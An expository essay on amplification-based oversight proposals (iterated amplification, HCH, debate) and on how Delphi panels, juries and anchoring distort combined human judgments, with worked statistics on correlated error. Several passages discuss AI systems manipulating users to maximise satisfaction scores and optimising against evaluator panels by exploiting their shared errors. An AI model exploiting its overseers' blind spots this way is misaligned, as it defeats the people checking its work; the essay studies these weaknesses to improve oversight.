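# How structured human deliberation protocols fail, and what that means for amplification schemes

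## Amplification schemes and the errors of combined judgments

Amplification schemes are proposals for supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for any one person to check. They combine many bounded judgments (answers from people who have little time or see only part of the problem) into one answer that none of those people could have reached alone. Researchers treat them as an approach to "scalable oversight", the problem of training capable AI with a limited supply of human attention. They remain mostly research proposals, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

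Training an AI system requires some signal of how good its outputs are. In the board game Go a program can count the score, and for a photograph a person can supply the right label. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do these tasks nor take in enough of the situation to judge how well somebody else is doing them. Waiting for results is slow, and rewarding a measurable stand-in is risky because a system that maximises user satisfaction scores, for example, may end up manipulating the users. AI agents already do software engineering and mathematical research, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) observes that even an expert would find it very hard to judge the full output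 of such an agent directly.

### Iterated amplification

Suppose a city has two designs for a public transit system and wants to know which is better. Nobody can answer well at a glance, but the question splits into smaller ones. A shortened version of the tree that Christiano and colleagues drew up looks like this:

- Which of the two designs is better?
  - How useful is each design?
    - How many people will use it, and can its bottlenecks carry them?
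    - Which groups of riders does it serve badly?
  - What does each design cost in total?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build?
    - How does this project differ from them?
  - What could go wrong with each design?

Iterated amplification trains a model on trees of this kind, one level at a time. It starts with a person and an untrained model, then runs four processes in parallel.

1. The person takes a question, puts a few subquestions to copies of the model, reads the replies and writes an answer. The system records every step.
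2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining the replies. This saves human time.
3. The imitator and the copies of the first model together answer many more questions.
4. The first model trains on those questions and answers, so that it learns to give in one step what the whole group gave in several. The improved model then serves as the assistant in step 1.

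At first the assistants' answers are useless and the person works alone. The model learns the simple answers that a person can give unaided. Once the assistants can supply those answers, the person can manage slightly harder questions, the model learns to answer those, and so on. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of the person. It learns only which answer goes with which question, so it may reach an answer by a quite different method from the team's tree.

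All of this assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues thought this easier to achieve than good teamwork among humans, because the copies need to help only a little, can work one after another, and have no office politics or conflicting interests. Those are fair reasons not to compare the copies too quickly with a committee. Unlike committee members, however, copies of one model all have the same gaps in their knowledge.

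The 2018 experiments used problems much simpler than transit planning. The researchers chose five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and had a hand-written algorithm split the questions in place of a person. The model learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. So the loop can be stable and efficient when the right way to split a question is already known. The researchers stressed that they had not tested whether people can split messy questions. They also found that accuracy fell with depth, since a question one level up is answered correctly only if several answers below it are right.

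*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and describes training M repeatedly to imitate Amp(M). If this training ran forever with perfect imitation, it could settle only on a model that already answers exactly as Amp(M) does. This ideal is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers with the help of a machine that answers as that same person would with the help of the same machine. On the transit question, the person at the top hands the cost question to a copy of themselves, who hands the comparable projects to another copy, and so on without end.

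HCH gives a fairly precise meaning to "what this person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for", but it does not guarantee that the conclusion would be good. A very cautious person keeps the tree close to their own judgment but limits what it can do. It is unclear whether any instructions would make the tree both capable and faithful to that person's judgment.

Amplification schemes rest on the hypothesis of factored cognition, that people who each see only a small piece of a problem can together do hard thinking. Ought, a non-profit research group, gave the hypothesis a concrete form in 2018. Each participant gets one question, a scratchpad, a budget for subquestions and a short time limit, for example 15 minutes. Different people answer the subquestions, and each knows only what the question and the replies contain, so any understanding that builds up has to be written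 down.

A tree of such workspaces can in principle run any algorithm, so if it fails on a problem, people working in short stints must have been unable to find the right algorithm. Ought named some cases where this looked likely. Solving a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook requires concepts that a reader has spent weeks absorbing, and checking a politician's claim involves adjusting impressions that are hard to put into words. Ought later tried the method with people.

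### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a different way to use small judgments to answer large questions. Two AI systems each state an answer, then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

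On the transit question, the first debater might favour design A. The second replies that the construction estimate for A is too low. The first cites a comparable project that was built for that amount, and the second points out that the comparable project had no tunnel. The judge now has to rule on little besides the tunnel. Amplification works through every branch of the tree, whereas a debate follows one path. That path can stand in for the whole tree only if both debaters are strong, because a strong debater with a better objection on another branch would have used it.

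Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge who can do only quick checks can handle the class of problems known as NP when checking a single proposed answer, and the class known as PSPACE when judging a debate between perfect players. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, and it includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge that follows an algorithm, so it shows what the format permits but not how well people would do.

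The judge in their one experiment was a program that had to name a handwritten digit from six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters named rival digits in advance and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a particular false digit.

The same researchers worried that human judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and that a debate explores only one line of evidence when many questions require weighing several. They suggested a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one possible remedy. They also thought that knowing more about when legal arguments before judges and juries reach the truth would help in designing debates.

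### Delphi panels, juries and expert elicitation

Courts, governments and engineers have long combined bounded judgments. In a Delphi study, panel members answer a question anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again in one or more further rounds. The organisers then take a statistic of the final answers, often the median, as the group's view.

A jury is a group of lay people, traditionally twelve in English-speaking countries, who hear evidence the parties have selected and then deliberate in private. They must agree on a single verdict or sum of money, under a rule such as unanimity or a large majority.

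Expert elicitation is a formal procedure in which experts estimate probabilities or quantities, such as the chance of a rare accident, when data are lacking. An analyst questions the experts, sometimes about separate parts of the problem, and combines their estimates by averaging or weighting them.

Like amplification schemes, all three use judges who could not settle the matter alone and a rule that combines their many answers into one. In both cases, the people who rely on the answer usually have no way to check it at the time. The main difference is who gets which question. A Delphi panel or a jury puts the same question to everybody, so errors may cancel. A question tree gives each person a different question, and an error low in the tree passes into the answers above it. In practice, a designer can combine the two approaches by putting several judges on each node of a tree or at the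 end of each debate.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), lists Delphi as one way to improve human judgment of AI-written research, along with better selection and training of judges and better review interfaces. Bowkis and colleagues expect such measures to fall short because human judgment is fundamentally limited, so they turn to protocols that split the task. But these protocols, they argue, assume that a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, when experts may well disagree about the subtasks too. They also argue that the protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine pieces of evidence whose uncertainties are correlated. If they are right, the weaknesses of human panels persist after the task is split.

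### What a hundred judgments are worth

Suppose a hundred people estimate the construction cost of design A and we average their estimates. Part of each person's error is random. One person misreads a table and another forgets the signalling, and these mistakes are independent and lean in no particular direction. If each person's random error has variance s² (the average squared error, when errors average out to zero), the random error in the mean of n estimates has variance s²/n. Averaging a hundred estimates therefore reduces the typical random error to a tenth of a single person's.

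Judges who have something in common do not err independently. If most of them looked up the same earlier project, and it happened to be a cheap one, their estimates all come in low. On the next question the shared source may be a dear one, and they all come in high. This is correlated error. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two judges, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Squaring the sum of the n errors and taking the average gives n terms of size s², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

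**s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)**

For n = 100 judges and r = 0.3, the bracketed term is 0.01 + 0.297 = 0.307. About 3.3 independent judges (1/0.307) would give the same variance.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this effect for information sources in general and remarked on how low the ceilings tend to be. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply the same formula to panels of AI judges. The equivalent number of independent judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), and for positive r it never exceeds 1/r:

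| Judges | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) starts from the desired precision and calculates how many judges are needed to reach it. At r = 0.3, 21 judges are as precise as three independent ones, and no number of judges can match four.

The formula applies to averages, and votes behave somewhat differently. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who all copy one common vote with some probability and otherwise vote independently. If that probability is 0.3, the correlation between votes is also 0.3. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 such voters is right about 87% of the time, compared with 65% for a majority of three independent voters. Calling the group "worth about three" independent voters would therefore badly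 understate its accuracy. But no number of voters can bring its error rate below 12%, because in the 30% of cases where everyone copies, the group is as fallible as one person.

Correlated error is also hard to see from inside the group. People tend to read agreement as a sign of accuracy, and statisticians routinely estimate the uncertainty of a mean from the spread of the answers. For the hundred judges above, the expected sample variance is 0.7s², because the shared part of the error moves all their answers together. Someone who assumed independence would estimate the variance of the mean at 0.007s² when it is 0.307s², and so would report a margin of error less than a sixth as wide as it should be. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared part cannot be identified from the judges' scores alone, because a group that overrates an answer by some amount produces the same scores as a group that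 is right about a better answer. Telling the two apart requires an outside check or a further assumption.

Systematic error, by contrast, keeps the same direction from one question to the next. If the judges underestimate construction costs by a typical amount b, the average squared error of their mean is b² plus the variance given above, and adding judges does not reduce b². But a planner who knows the true costs of fifty finished projects can measure b and add it to the judges' mean on the next one. This correction does not remove the random error that judges share when they rely on the same misleading source, because that error averages out over the fifty projects used to measure b.

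Shared error does more harm when an AI system is trained against a panel than it does in a jury, because the system can search for it. Afrin and Shihab study a generator that produces K candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If errors are roughly normal, the expected loss in quality compared with the best candidate is at most 2√(2v log K), where v is the variance of the panel's mean error. Adding independent judges pushes v, and so the bound, towards zero, but if the judges' errors have a correlation of r = 0.3, v never falls below 0.3s², where s² is the variance of a single judge's error, however many judges are added.

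## Delphi experiments: opinions converge more than they improve

The formula for correlated error treats r, the correlation between judges' errors, as fixed, but the Delphi procedure can change it. Panel members answer the first round alone, so their errors are correlated only through what they already had in common. Before the second round they all see the same summary, and as they move toward it their errors become more alike. Agreement almost always grows. To test whether accuracy also grows, researchers at RAND, the American research organisation where the method began, asked panels questions whose answers the researchers could look up.

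### How a Delphi study runs

OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, sets out the classic procedure, which goes roughly as follows.

1. The organisers choose a panel and send each member a questionnaire.
2. For each question the organisers work out the median and the quartiles, the two values that bound the middle half of the answers.
3. Every member receives these figures and may revise. In many studies, members whose answers lie far from the rest also give their reasons, which the organisers pass on without names.
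4. The organisers repeat the cycle until answers stop changing much.

Suppose five members estimate the number of telephones in a country at 2, 4, 5, 9 and 60 million. The median is 5 million and the quartiles are 4 and 9 million. The member who said 60 million learns from these figures that everyone else's estimate is far lower, but not who the others are or why they think so. If that member lowers the estimate to 9 million, the range shrinks from 58 million to 7 million and the median stays at 5 million.

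RAND's researchers designed each feature of Delphi to counter a known fault of committees. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, controlled feedback keeps out irrelevant discussion, and a statistical group answer lets dissenters keep their views. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that the spread of answers narrows mostly between the first and second rounds. *The Delphi Technique* (1986) found that panels in a six-round study had settled by the fourth round. Settling shows only that people have stopped changing their answers, which may still be wrong.

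### The RAND experiments of 1968

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported ten experiments with 14 groups of 11 to 30 members, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. The members, paid university students mostly from UCLA, estimated almanac figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 or of women marines at the end of the Second World War. Few people know such figures, but most know something relevant to them. Answers to one question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so Dalkey measured errors as ratios, treating an answer of twice the true figure as no more wrong than an answer of half of it.

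Two of the experiments compared feedback with discussion. In the first, ten graduate students formed two groups of five and answered twenty questions. Each group discussed half the questions and answered the other half by anonymous questionnaire, and the questions one group discussed were the ones the other answered by questionnaire. The discussion groups had a randomly chosen leader and a set routine of listing what the members knew, finding several routes to an estimate, weighing them and agreeing on a number if possible. The questionnaire medians were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion groups on 7. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in four.

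In the second experiment, 23 people answered alone, saw the medians and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three before each gave a final answer. For that experiment and three other comparisons, the table shows the number of questions on which the group median moved closer to the truth, stayed the same or moved further away.

| What came between the two answers | Closer | Unchanged | Further away |
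|---|---|---|---|
| Median and quartiles, eleven groups together | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Median and quartiles, the panel of 23 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Discussion in small groups, same panel, afterwards | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Nothing, asked again after 24 hours | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Nothing, asked again after half an hour | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Discussion changed the median on 17 of the 20 questions, with almost no net benefit. This only weakly supports the claim in Dalkey's summary that discussion made estimates worse more often than not, and he conceded that the experiments gave no clear and simple outcome. The results better fit his narrower conclusion that discussion has no advantage over simply pooling people's estimates.

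The main result, in the first row, is that 64% of the 140 medians that moved got closer to the truth. Of the eleven groups, no group had more medians get worse than improve. This would rarely happen by chance, so the feedback did help on average. But on 131 of the 220 questions, the second round left the median unchanged or made it worse, and Dalkey did not find the improvement particularly impressive. Part of the explanation is that many first-round medians were already close to the truth, so most possible changes would have made them worse.

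### The pull of the median

Individual answers changed much more than the medians did. Dalkey compared how far people moved with how far their first answers were from the group median and from the truth. Both distances mattered, and he likened them to two forces acting on a person's opinion, with the pull toward the median much stronger. Nobody had told the panel the truth, so the pull toward it must have come from something its members partly knew. Perhaps people with bad first answers were less sure of them, but Dalkey could not explain the effect from his data.

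Moving toward the middle makes people more accurate on average even if the group has learned nothing. For any set of estimates,

**(error of the mean)² = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates**

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people estimate 70, 110 and 150. Their mean is 110, so its squared error is 100. The average squared individual error is about 1,167, and the variance of the estimates is about 1,067. If everyone then moves halfway to the mean, the estimates become 90, 110 and 130. The average squared individual error falls by more than two thirds, to about 367, but the mean is still 110. The typical panellist now has a better number to act on, but an organiser who wanted one number from the panel has gained nothing.

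For the group's answer to change, some people must move further than others. Dalkey split each panel, question by question, into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts were usually more accurate. For example, if the truth is 100, and half the panel holds out at an average of 110 while the other half starts at an average of 170, the group mean is 140. If the swingers then move halfway to that mean, their average falls to 155 and the group mean to 132.5. The group improves because the swingers started further from the truth. This mechanism explains part of the gain in Dalkey's data, and it works only where the holdouts are also better informed.

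Convergence also makes the spread of answers understate the error. In the first round, the spread was a useful sign of how far to trust the answers. On the questions where members felt most confident on average, the median was typically off by a factor of about 1.15 when the answers were close together and nearly 5 when they were widely scattered, though some of these groups of questions were small. After feedback, a given spread went with a larger error than before. Dalkey concluded that the panels had converged too much, because accuracy had not risen as much as agreement. Anyone who sees only the last round of a Delphi study will therefore tend to overrate its precision. The first-round answers are a better guide, and keeping them takes no extra work.

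### Panels shown false summaries

If people move toward a median because it fits what they know, they should show some resistance to a false one. Several researchers tested this by giving their panels made-up results. O'Brien cites three such experiments, including Cyphert and Gant's 1970 study of opinion in teacher education, and reports that average opinion shifted toward the made-up figures in the second round.

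In another of the three, published in 1975, people rated the importance of nine goals for an imaginary transport project. In the first round, the panel seemed to agree on one goal, keeping costs down, but the organisers reported a false average for it. Some people then moved their ratings toward that average. The organisers reported the true results of the second round, and by the third the ratings had returned almost to where they began, though a slight shift remained.

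The importance of a goal is a matter of opinion, and people may reasonably defer to others about it. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, used a task with right answers, estimating the areas of irregular shapes. The panel members had a background in mathematics and more than enough skill for it, but most still moved toward the false group answer. Further rounds strengthened the effect, and people generally grew more confident. In a 1977 test, two groups of thirty US Air Force officers judged the same thirty statements, and each group received false statistics on a different fifteen. The officers also moved toward the false figures, and extra rounds moved them further, but their confidence fell overall.

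It would be a mistake to read these results as proof that panel members are foolish. Someone who is unsure of an area, and hears that twenty competent people put it a third higher, has good reason to revise. The problem lies with whoever later treats the agreement as evidence. Convergence multiplies the odds that a median is right by the ratio

**P(panel converges | median right) / P(panel converges | median wrong)**

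Suppose panels converged 90% of the time when their median was good and 80% of the time when it was bad. Seeing a panel converge would then raise a 50% chance that its median was good to only 53%. None of these experiments measured the two rates, but their panels readily converged on wrong figures, so convergence can't be many times more likely when the median is good than when it is bad.

*Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* (Birko, Dove and Özdemir, 2015) simulated panels whose experts gave random scores from 1 to 10 in the first round. In each of the next two rounds, the experts moved toward the average of the nearest cluster of scores. The study varied the size of that move from nothing to the whole distance. This changed Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, by 0.504 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Seven of the nine consensus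 measures changed by at least 0.2. The interquartile range hardly responded to conformity but was the most sensitive to the number of experts. A Delphi study can therefore report a respectable level of consensus that reflects only how readily its members adjust their scores toward those of others.

### Sackman's critique and the later record

The harshest criticism of the method came from RAND, which had developed it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined some 150 Delphi studies and related publications and called the consensus they reached "manipulated group suggestion". He compared it to a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, which relied on the fact that a fixed point of light seems to drift in a dark room. People who estimated the drift alone gave different figures, but once they heard one another's estimates, they settled on a common figure within a few rounds,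 even though the light had not moved.

Sackman also drew on a 1938 study by McGregor, who asked people to predict the next year's membership of the Communist Party of the United States. With no information, the middle half of the predictions ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Given the correct figures for past years, the middle half ran from 33,000 to 38,000. Given figures five times too large, it ran from 160,000 to 180,000. Sackman thought roughly the same thing happens in a second Delphi round. The comparison is loose, because McGregor's subjects thought they were looking at membership statistics, and people who trust a statistic should extrapolate from it. The study is better evidence of how far false figures can move an estimate than of how much people defer to each other's guesses.

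Sackman also objected to the questions. Many Delphi studies ask when some development will be in "widespread use". Because each respondent has to decide what that means, the answers cannot be scored, and their median combines dates for different events. Sackman timed himself on a questionnaire of 207 items. It took him 65 minutes, or 19 seconds an item, and he had no confidence in his answers. Dalkey's data partly support quick judgment. When he varied the time limit, errors were smallest at about 30 seconds and rose again at one and two minutes. But his students had nothing to look up and little to work out, which makes their task different from forecasting a technology.

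Sackman thought the comparisons between Delphi and committees were unfair to the committees, and on this point the evidence supports him. Dalkey's discussion groups had leaders chosen by lot. In a 1966 dissertation that supporters often cited, Campbell had graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi panels were more accurate on 13 and the rival groups on 2, but the rival groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each index whether or not they were making progress. In a 1970 study by Farquhar, face-to-face groups did better than Delphi groups at estimating the work needed for a piece of software. Sackman called their advantage substantial, while OBrien notes that it was not statistically significant.

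Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, dismissed the critique as a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested mostly on misconception, and a journal devoted an issue to replies. O'Brien, reviewing the research a few years later, still found the method's validity unestablished. In 1999, Rowe and Wright collected the experimental comparisons in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi panels beat statistical groups in 12 studies, lost in 2 and tied in 2. Statistical groups simply pool their members' separate answers. Against ordinary discussion groups, Delphi panels won in 5 studies, lost in 1 and tied in 2.

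This record is better than Sackman's account suggests, and it counts against his recommendation that institutions stop using Delphi until someone had validated it properly. But a count of wins does not show how large they were, and on Dalkey's figures they could be small. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures. They also warned that laboratory versions differ from the method as first conceived in the panel's expertise and the kind of feedback, and argued that a well-run Delphi might do better. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with their review, adds that few validation studies exist and that these often leave out the relevant conditions.

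Whether students are a fair substitute for experts is hard to settle. OBrien describes a study of how technology would affect American values, first run with 58 scientists and science administrators. It gave much the same answers when repeated with 192 engineering students and then with 43 sociology students. In another study, 26 specialists and 25 housewives differed remarkably little about the future of communication services in the home. The groups agreed, but nobody could yet say whether they were right. Among tasks where quality could be judged, OBrien's review includes one clear exception to this similarity, in which experts drew up better health plans than consumers did. Panels in the field also lose members between rounds (about 80% in one study he cites), so a final consensus may leave out the people who disagreed.

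### Thinking again, and what to feed back

In a second round, people can reconsider their answers as well as see a summary of the group's, and either might produce the gain. Dalkey tried to separate the two effects by asking two groups the same questions again with no feedback. As the table shows, one group did no better or worse overall, and the other got slightly worse. He then gave both groups the usual medians and quartiles. The second group improved on 9 questions and got worse on 5, but the first improved on 6 and got worse on 6, so his claim of a definite improvement with feedback looks too strong.

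Boje and Murnighan (1978), in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, found the opposite pattern. They asked 324 students to answer four problems three times each, such as estimating the diameter of Jupiter or the number of dollar bills that weigh a pound. Between trials, some students read other group members' written answers and reasons, some shared their answers in turn and then talked face to face, and some reconsidered the problem alone. The average answers became more accurate among students working alone but less accurate in the two interacting conditions, even as the students in those conditions grew more confident.

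That result is suggestive but fragile. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no pair of averages differed reliably, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers scored errors by size alone, ignoring direction. The "groups" of people working alone were also random draws from a pool of 70, so the same person could appear in several. Under the stricter scoring, both the solitary and the written conditions were still more accurate than face-to-face exchange. The students liked face-to-face exchange best and thought it the most effective.

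A more promising line of work changed the feedback panelists received. Dalkey suspected that they treated the median as a target, and proposed telling them only where they stood in the distribution. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran tested this in *The Delphi Method, IV* (1970) and found it no better than giving the median and quartiles. When they added a relevant fact to the usual feedback, accuracy rose significantly and panelists changed more of their answers. Dalkey had earlier found that sharing panelists' own reasons did not help, and remarked that adding opinion to opinion may bring quickly diminishing returns.

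This distinction matters whenever judgments are combined. A person in a question tree receives answers to narrower questions, which are more like added facts than like other people's votes on the same question. The RAND result is encouraging if those answers are true, but McGregor's subjects are the closer precedent if they are false.

### Herding and information cascades

Later experiments studied social influence without an expert panel. Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing asked people factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in a given year, let them revise their answers, and varied how much they learned of others' answers. According to the summary in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (Girard, Pavlov and Wilson, 2016), more information about others made answers less diverse and people more confident, but reduced overall accuracy. Critics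 have challenged that interpretation, and a similar study using different statistical tests found that more feedback led to better group decisions.

Some of the disagreement may come from whether researchers measure the accuracy of individuals or of the group's mean. By the identity given earlier, a loss of diversity can make the typical individual more accurate while the group's mean stays the same. If the loss is large enough, individuals can improve even when the mean gets somewhat worse. Researchers could therefore look at the same answers and correctly conclude either that influence helped individuals or that it harmed the group.

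The pattern of who sees whom matters too. Suppose that people keep averaging what they see until they agree, and that one prominent person ends up with weight w in the final answer while the other n − 1 share the rest equally. If first estimates have independent errors with variance s², the variance of the final answer is

**s²(w² + (1 − w)²/(n − 1))**

If 40 people make independent errors, each with variance s², the error of their equally weighted average has variance s²/40. If one prominent person gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the variance rises to about 0.256s², roughly what an equally weighted average of four people would give. A Delphi summary guards against this by giving everyone equal weight.

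Experiments on networks have not produced a simple rule for how much people should see of each other's answers. Girard and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of twenty solved logic problems better when their members had more connections. They also describe a simulation in which groups settled too early on hard problems when information spread fast, and an online experiment that found the opposite.

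The order in which people give their opinions can do as much damage as the shape of their network. In one example, urn A holds two red balls and one blue, and urn B holds two blue and one red. A coin toss picks one of the urns. People then take turns drawing a ball from it, looking at it privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it is. The first person follows their ball. If the second person's ball points to the other urn, the evidence is balanced, and we can assume they follow their own ball.

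Suppose the first two people both say A. The third person can infer two red draws. If their own ball is blue, the odds are still 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1 for A, so they say A. They would have said A with a red ball too, so the fourth person learns nothing from their announcement. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after. The group stops learning after two draws, even though each person reasons correctly from what they can see. Economists call this an information cascade.

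The first two balls both point the wrong way with probability 1/9 and both point the right way with probability 4/9. Otherwise the two announcements cancel out and the process starts over, so a cascade is wrong one time in five, however long the queue. If 101 people wrote down their guesses before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

A Delphi panel avoids the worst of this because everyone answers the first round at the same time, so the organisers collect all the private information before panellists can influence each other. Later rounds can still obscure that information if the organisers publish only the final median.

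### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Girard and colleagues ran a multiple-choice version of Delphi with 52 students, five questions and ten rounds per question. Each question had one right answer, one wrong answer and the option "I am not sure". A right answer earned 10 tokens, a wrong one nothing, and "not sure" 6, so choosing an answer had a higher expected reward only for students who were more than 60% confident in it. This gave unsure students a reason to say so, which let the researchers distinguish a question's difficulty (the share of people who do not answer correctly at first) from its trickiness (the share who choose the wrong answer).

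Two of the five questions were about equally difficult but differed greatly in trickiness. The trickiest was the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, where the obvious answer is wrong. The group's eventual accuracy depended strongly on trickiness. On tricky questions, people often gave the wrong answer with confidence, and seeing one another's answers made matters worse. The participants were anonymous students who saw only counts of answers, so the influence did not depend on status or persuasion.

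Most of the learning came from people who first answered "not sure". Averaged over the questions, about half of them were right by the tenth round, compared with about a quarter of those who began with the wrong answer. People who began right stayed right about 90% of the time. At those rates, if 20% of people began with the right answer, 58% would end with it if everyone else began unsure, and 38% if everyone else began wrong. The real gap may well be wider, since unsure people tend to copy the more common answer. On a tricky question, the more common answer is wrong, and the people who chose it resist changing their minds.

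## Mock juries setting damages: anchoring and the upward shift

Jurors who set punitive damages, which are awarded on top of the victim's compensation to punish the defendant, have to turn a moral judgment into a sum of money. The Delphi panels at RAND, by contrast, estimated things that somebody could count, such as telephones.

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, split setting damages into three steps. A juror first judges how outrageous the defendant's conduct was, then decides how severely to punish it, taking the harm into account, and finally picks a dollar amount. The researchers gave personal-injury cases to people eligible for jury service, who largely agreed about outrage and the right severity of punishment, but whose dollar awards were far more erratic. The same was true of "synthetic juries", which the researchers created by combining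 the answers of individuals who never met.

Suppose three jurors all think that case B deserves twice the punishment of case A. The first would award $100,000 in A and $200,000 in B, the second $1 million and $2 million, and the third $10 million and $20 million. They agree on how the cases compare, yet their awards for the same case differ by a factor of 100. If the third juror decides case A and the first decides case B, the award for the milder offence is fifty times as large. The dollar scale has a zero but no upper limit, and jurors can't work out from the evidence how many dollars amount to a severe punishment.

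### What deliberation did to the awards

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) tested whether jurors who talk to each other settle on a sensible common scale. The study put more than 3,000 jury-eligible citizens in more than 500 mock juries, about six people to a jury. It compared each jury's decision with the median of its members' judgments before deliberation, both in dollars and on a rating scale of punishment severity.

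The dollar verdicts were systematically higher than the medians, a pattern the researchers called a "severity shift", whereas deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. Deliberation also made the already erratic dollar awards more erratic, even though simply pooling six opinions should have made them steadier. Part of the reason may be arithmetical. If deliberation only doubled every jury's median, it would also double the dollar gap between any two juries.

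Nobody can check a punitive award against a known correct amount, so the upward shift alone does not prove that the juries got worse. People judging alone may set awards too low. The growing unpredictability is harder to defend, because if two juries give very different awards in the same case, at least one must be wrong.

The ratings fit what psychologists call group polarization, in which a group whose members lean one way before a discussion leans further that way after it. One common explanation is that members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, including some that are new to them. Another is that people shift their views once they learn where the others stand, because they want to seem at least as committed.

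If polarization were the only effect, we would expect lenient juries to cut their awards. To explain the general rise, Sunstein and colleagues proposed a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for higher awards persuade people more than arguments for lower ones. For example, a juror who wants a larger sum might say that a big company would hardly notice $1 million, while a juror who wants a smaller one would have to defend a company that everyone has just condemned. The earlier experiment had found that the size of the firm strongly affected awards.

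Averaging could also raise awards without any juror persuading another. If six jurors start at $100,000, $200,000, $500,000, $1 million, $2 million and $10 million, their median is $750,000 but their mean is $2.3 million, so a jury that averages its members' figures would award about three times its median. The increase would be an aggregation artifact, meaning that it comes from the combining rule and not from the jurors' views. But averaging does not explain the ratings, because it would tend to lower high ratings and deliberation raised them. On a scale from 0 to 8, jurors who rate a bad case 3, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 have a median of 7 but a mean of 6.5, because an outlier among high ratings can only be on the low side.

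### The sum the plaintiff asks for

Jurors who have no scale of their own for damages may base their award on the first number they hear, an effect called anchoring. In 1996, Chapman and Bornstein gave 56 mock jurors the same evidence in a lawsuit over birth-control pills but varied the sum the plaintiff requested. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* reports that awards rose with the request, even when it reached $1 billion.

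*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) reports that the larger requests in this experiment raised awards without changing how severe the jurors thought the harm was. The jurors therefore don't seem to have taken a larger request as a sign of worse injury, although it could be one, since badly injured people have reason to ask for more. The finding fits the theory that an anchor changes how people translate a judgment into numbers but not the judgment itself. A rival theory holds that people consider whether the anchor could be the right answer, which brings to mind facts that support it.

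The evidence on liability complicates the first theory. The Law Project also reports that jurors who heard larger requests were more inclined to think the defendant liable, which is a belief about what happened rather than a dollar amount. Later jury simulations found a small effect in the opposite direction, perhaps because a greedy demand made the plaintiff less credible. The 1996 experiment had about 14 people for each request, too few to settle the matter.

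Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 results from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Seeing an anchor moved decisions toward it by 0.58 standard deviations, compared with seeing no number. If answers were normally distributed, the average person who saw a high anchor would give a higher number than about 72% of people who saw no anchor. The gap between groups who saw high and low anchors was 0.91 standard deviations. Both figures are probably too large, because studies that find small or null effects are less likely to be published. A standard correction for missing studies reduced the two figures to 0.40 and 0.62.

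The pull varied with the kind of number. These are the uncorrected effects compared with seeing no number:

| Number shown | Results combined | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cap on damages | 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 to 1.87 |
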